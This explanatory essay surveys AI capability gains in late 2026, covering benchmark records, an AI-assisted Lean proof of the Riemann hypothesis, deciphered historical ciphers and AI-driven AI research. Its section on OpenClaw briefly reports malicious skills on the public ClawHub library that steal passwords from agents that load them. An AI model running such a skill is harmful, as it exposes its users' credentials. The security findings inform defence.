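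On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the trend of 14 points a year, a five-point rise should take about 4.3 months. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) dates Astra's release to 3 September, so this rise took about 2.2 months, about twice as fast as the trend.

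The table compares this step with some earlier ones.

| New record | Points gained | Months since the last record | Months of trend growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

Progress on the index is uneven, so one rapid gain is weak evidence of a lasting change. Epoch's trend line, extended to 9 November, gives a score of about 168, and the 90 percent prediction interval has an upper bound of about 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range.

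Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 rather than 169. Fable 5.2 is a borderline case of a sudden gain because, if the top of the scale had moved up by three points since Epoch fitted its trend, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the older version, comfortably inside the expected range.

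The index shows a clearer sudden gain in 2024. The highest score was 130 in June and had been rising by about 6 points a year. By December, OpenAI's o1 had reached 142.7, a gain of nearly 13 points, or about two years of growth at the old rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which used data from further back, put the old rate at about 8 points a year, but the 2024 rise was still much faster than that.

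o1 was one of the first reasoning models. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, which changed its weights, and it also used more computation on each answer. None of this required agents to share anything with one another, so the gain fits the raw-cognition account better than the cultural one. Epoch says only that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and developers were improving other things at the same time.

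OpenAI's lead didn't last long. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored 139.7. In November 2026 Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2 eight days after Fable's release. Both cases support Hanson's view that rivals soon catch up, although we can't tell from the index whether they copied an idea or had been working on it independently.

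### When a score leaps and ability doesn't

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose far more sharply over the same period. The index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design or data work. According to the news site The Decoder, it includes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. A project counts only if human evaluators rate the AI's work at least as good as what a paid professional produced.

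When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, or about six. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects as GPT-6 Astra, although it was only five points ahead on the Capabilities Index.

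A pass mark can produce this kind of leap even when ability rises steadily. Suppose the quality of an agent's projects follows a bell curve, and at first only the best 2.5 percent pass. The next table shows what happens if average quality rises in steps of half a standard deviation.

| Rise in average quality (standard deviations) | Projects that pass | Extra projects from this step |
|---|---|---|
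| 0 | 2.5% | |
| 0.5 | 7% | 5 points |
| 1.0 | 17% | 10 points |
| 1.5 | 32% | 15 points |
| 2.0 | 52% | 19 points |

Early improvements mostly turn bad work into mediocre work, which still fails, while later ones make a large amount of nearly acceptable work good enough to pass. In raw percentage points, progress on the index was more than three times as fast after mid-2026 as before it, but it was only about one and a half times as fast if the quality of work is assumed to follow a bell curve. Nobody knows whether it does, so the calculation can't rule out a larger jump in ability.

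The leap still matters to customers, because an almost finished animation isn't much use. An agent's usefulness may therefore rise abruptly even if its skill improves gradually.

The scores don't separate the model's contribution from that of its tools, either. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newer models it tested in mid-2026 had "stronger agent scaffolding". The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 4.17 percent with a different scaffold. Some of the increase to 15.8 percent probably came from the new scaffold, but the amount is unknown because there is no score for Opus 4.6 in the new scaffold or for Fable 5 in the old one.

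FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, provides a cleaner comparison because Epoch tested the models in its own standard scaffold. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved less than 10 percent of the hardest group and Fable 5 solved 88 percent. The second figure is for a revised set of problems, but the revision probably doesn't explain most of such a large difference. The new model's gain could have come from greater scale, better training or new mathematical material in the training data, and only some of these correspond to a better brain.

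The developers' explanations do little to narrow down the cause of these gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and investment in initial training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing capacity to run AI agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, which lets people give agents more attempts and more time.

Recent gains have been broad but uneven. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 scored much better than Opus 5.5 on some tests and hardly better on others. Opus 5.5 still did better on two tests in which a judge rates finished work. But Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, including on tasks it was not specifically trained for. The raw-cognition account predicts this kind of spillover. It explains the large differences between tests less well,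 unless the tests differ in how close earlier models were to passing them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about where a certain function equals zero. If true, the rule would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are distributed. Proving it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

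The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. The proof directly depends on only one existing library, Mathlib, a shared collection of formal mathematics that volunteers have built up over years. Mathlib already contained an exact statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added this statement and much of the basic theory of the function Riemann studied.

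Mathlib therefore supplied the foundations, but the new code was much larger. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules that had to compile and 8,322 files from Mathlib. These counts don't include informal sources. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books about the hypothesis, and a model trained on human writing may have learned from many of them. A Lean file records which formal results a step uses but not where the idea for the step came from.

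The proof also became a shared knowledge store as it grew. Once Lean has checked a result, any later file can use it without proving it again, whether one agent or a thousand wrote the files. Results are therefore copied very accurately and tested reliably, a combination that should allow the fastest progress if Byrnes's argument is right. However, the store doesn't show who had the important ideas.

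Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that the mathematician chose the direction at first and the model did more and more of the work later. But this is a participant's brief summary, and each one's contribution would be hard to measure even with a full record, because an early suggestion can save months of searching but is worthless if nobody can carry out the rest of the proof.

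Checking the proof relied on other shared work. Lean's users recommend running several independent checking programs, in case one has a bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner recounts that AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, which prompted him to write a checker that is itself formally proved correct. It was ready just before the proof appeared. Without these programs, nobody could have reviewed the proof's 17 million lines in a day.

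Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Claude's proof was certified, and that they were still working through it at that point. If the draft is correct, two different efforts reached the same result at almost the same time. That would suggest that accumulated mathematics had brought the problem within reach, much as the collective-brain view of invention predicts. The case for crediting the new model becomes stronger if the draft is wrong.

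So far, people have verified Claude's proof much better than they understand it. Williams says it is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. The students in Lille similarly built faster wheels without knowing why they were fast. People may come to understand the proof sooner, because a version posted on 25 November has only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed that version too.

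It is unclear whether the proof was a sudden gain, but it did surprise people. In one survey, expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. But a problem is either solved or unsolved, which makes it an extreme case of a test with a pass mark. The proof also followed a rapid series of other results. According to Williams, OpenAI announced in May that a language model had settled a moderately famous conjecture, then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results in October. The proof looks less like an isolated leap as the latest in that series, though six months is a very short time for so many results.

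### Dozens of old ciphers

Progress on historical ciphers came in a similar burst in autumn 2026, when people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of coded messages that had defeated earlier readers. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of the list with AI since mid-September, according to the AFP report *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026).

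The timing suggests that better models caused the burst. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, and the burst began within about two weeks. Tomokiyo's list already existed, so it can't have triggered the burst, but it probably made it larger. Someone had found the messages in archives and made them public, so a new model had a large supply of problems to try. This was a fairly ordinary overhang, in which people had prepared the problems and needed only a better solver.

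Enthusiasts may also have learned from one another. The first successes would have encouraged others to try AI, and a good way of presenting a cipher to a model is easy to copy. Ciphers suit collective effort because a correct solution usually turns gibberish into a sensible message. Someone could test whether this learning mattered by giving the same ciphers to the best models from August, using the methods that worked in September. If the older models solved most of them, the September successes would have come more from people learning how to use AI than from better models.

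### AI that works on AI

A larger jump could come from AI systems improving their successors, one of two ways Pope thought a fast takeoff might still happen. The laboratories' reports differ on how much AI systems are already doing this.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates by type of work ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

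Doubling the completion rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose tasks of this length take up half of a researcher's time, and agents do 46 percent of them without needing checks. The researcher saves 23 percent of the working day and does about 1.3 times as much work. Checking would reduce the benefit, while running experiments that nobody had time for before would increase it. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. They may have learned to pick suitable ones, which would make the agents' improvement look larger than it is, or started handing over harder ones, which would make it look smaller.

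In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computation and more investment in the organisation.

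In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, since AI could contribute a great deal to each model without yet making the models arrive faster. But the October report was based on measurements, and his remark is too vague to outweigh them.

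The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the acceleration has begun. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

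Those who expect progress to accelerate rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that estimate is right, and the speed-up grows as the models improve, progress could rise above the old trend quite quickly. However, Google DeepMind's measurements have stayed steady, so the estimate may not apply to other laboratories. Fable 5.2's score could reflect an acceleration, ordinary variation around the trend, or a large increase in computation. Several more record scores above the trend would be harder to explain as luck, but they still wouldn't show how much of the extra speed came from AI doing research.

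### Agents that share skills in public

Most of these gains came with new weights. If AI systems are going to build up a culture of their own while their weights stay fixed, early signs should appear among the agents people already use.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, became popular in early 2026. It can take on new tasks with skills from ClawHub, a public library that users can add to, so a method that one person or agent works out can reach thousands of others. This is close to a shared knowledge store, except that people have often written or selected its contents.

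The library also spread harmful material. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. A copied skill can steal passwords as well as do useful work such as sorting invoices, and an agent that can't tell the difference may use a harmful skill without detecting the danger.

Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post messages and reply to one another. It attracted a lot of attention because some agents appeared to be founding religions and discussing their owners. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that more than 93 percent of comments in the forum's first days received no reply, and that about a third of messages were exact copies of a few templates. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could post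 as if they were agents. It's therefore often unclear whether a striking post came from an agent acting on its own, an agent following its owner's instructions, or a person.

These cases establish that deployed agents can pass on text and code on a large scale. Public counts of skills and posts don't measure whether agents became more capable as the store grew, so they can't establish accumulation. The controlled experiments by Weng and colleagues and by Liu involved far fewer agents but are much better evidence about accumulation.

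### Organisations as the slow step

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that rapid gains in capability need not transform society rapidly. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic model, for instance, still has to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes, retrain staff and reorganise appointments.

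They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. The record partly supports this. The Riemann proof and the ciphers had unusually clear tests of success. By contrast, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, not even the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Scores on the Remote Labor Index are evidence on the other side, because they rose very fast even though its projects are varied and people judge the results.

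Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. Their argument is about how quickly AI has effects, so it could be right even if the AI Futures Project is right about capabilities. It fits the cultural account of human history, in which a better tool often mattered only after people changed how they worked together.

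That argument is weaker for organisations made up largely of AI agents. If Patel is right that a company could copy its whole AI staff with their habits, a new way of working might spread in days, without years of retraining. Such a company would still have to deal with human customers, courts and regulators. AI research has fewer of these constraints than medicine or law, which may be why forecasters who expect sudden change look for it there first.
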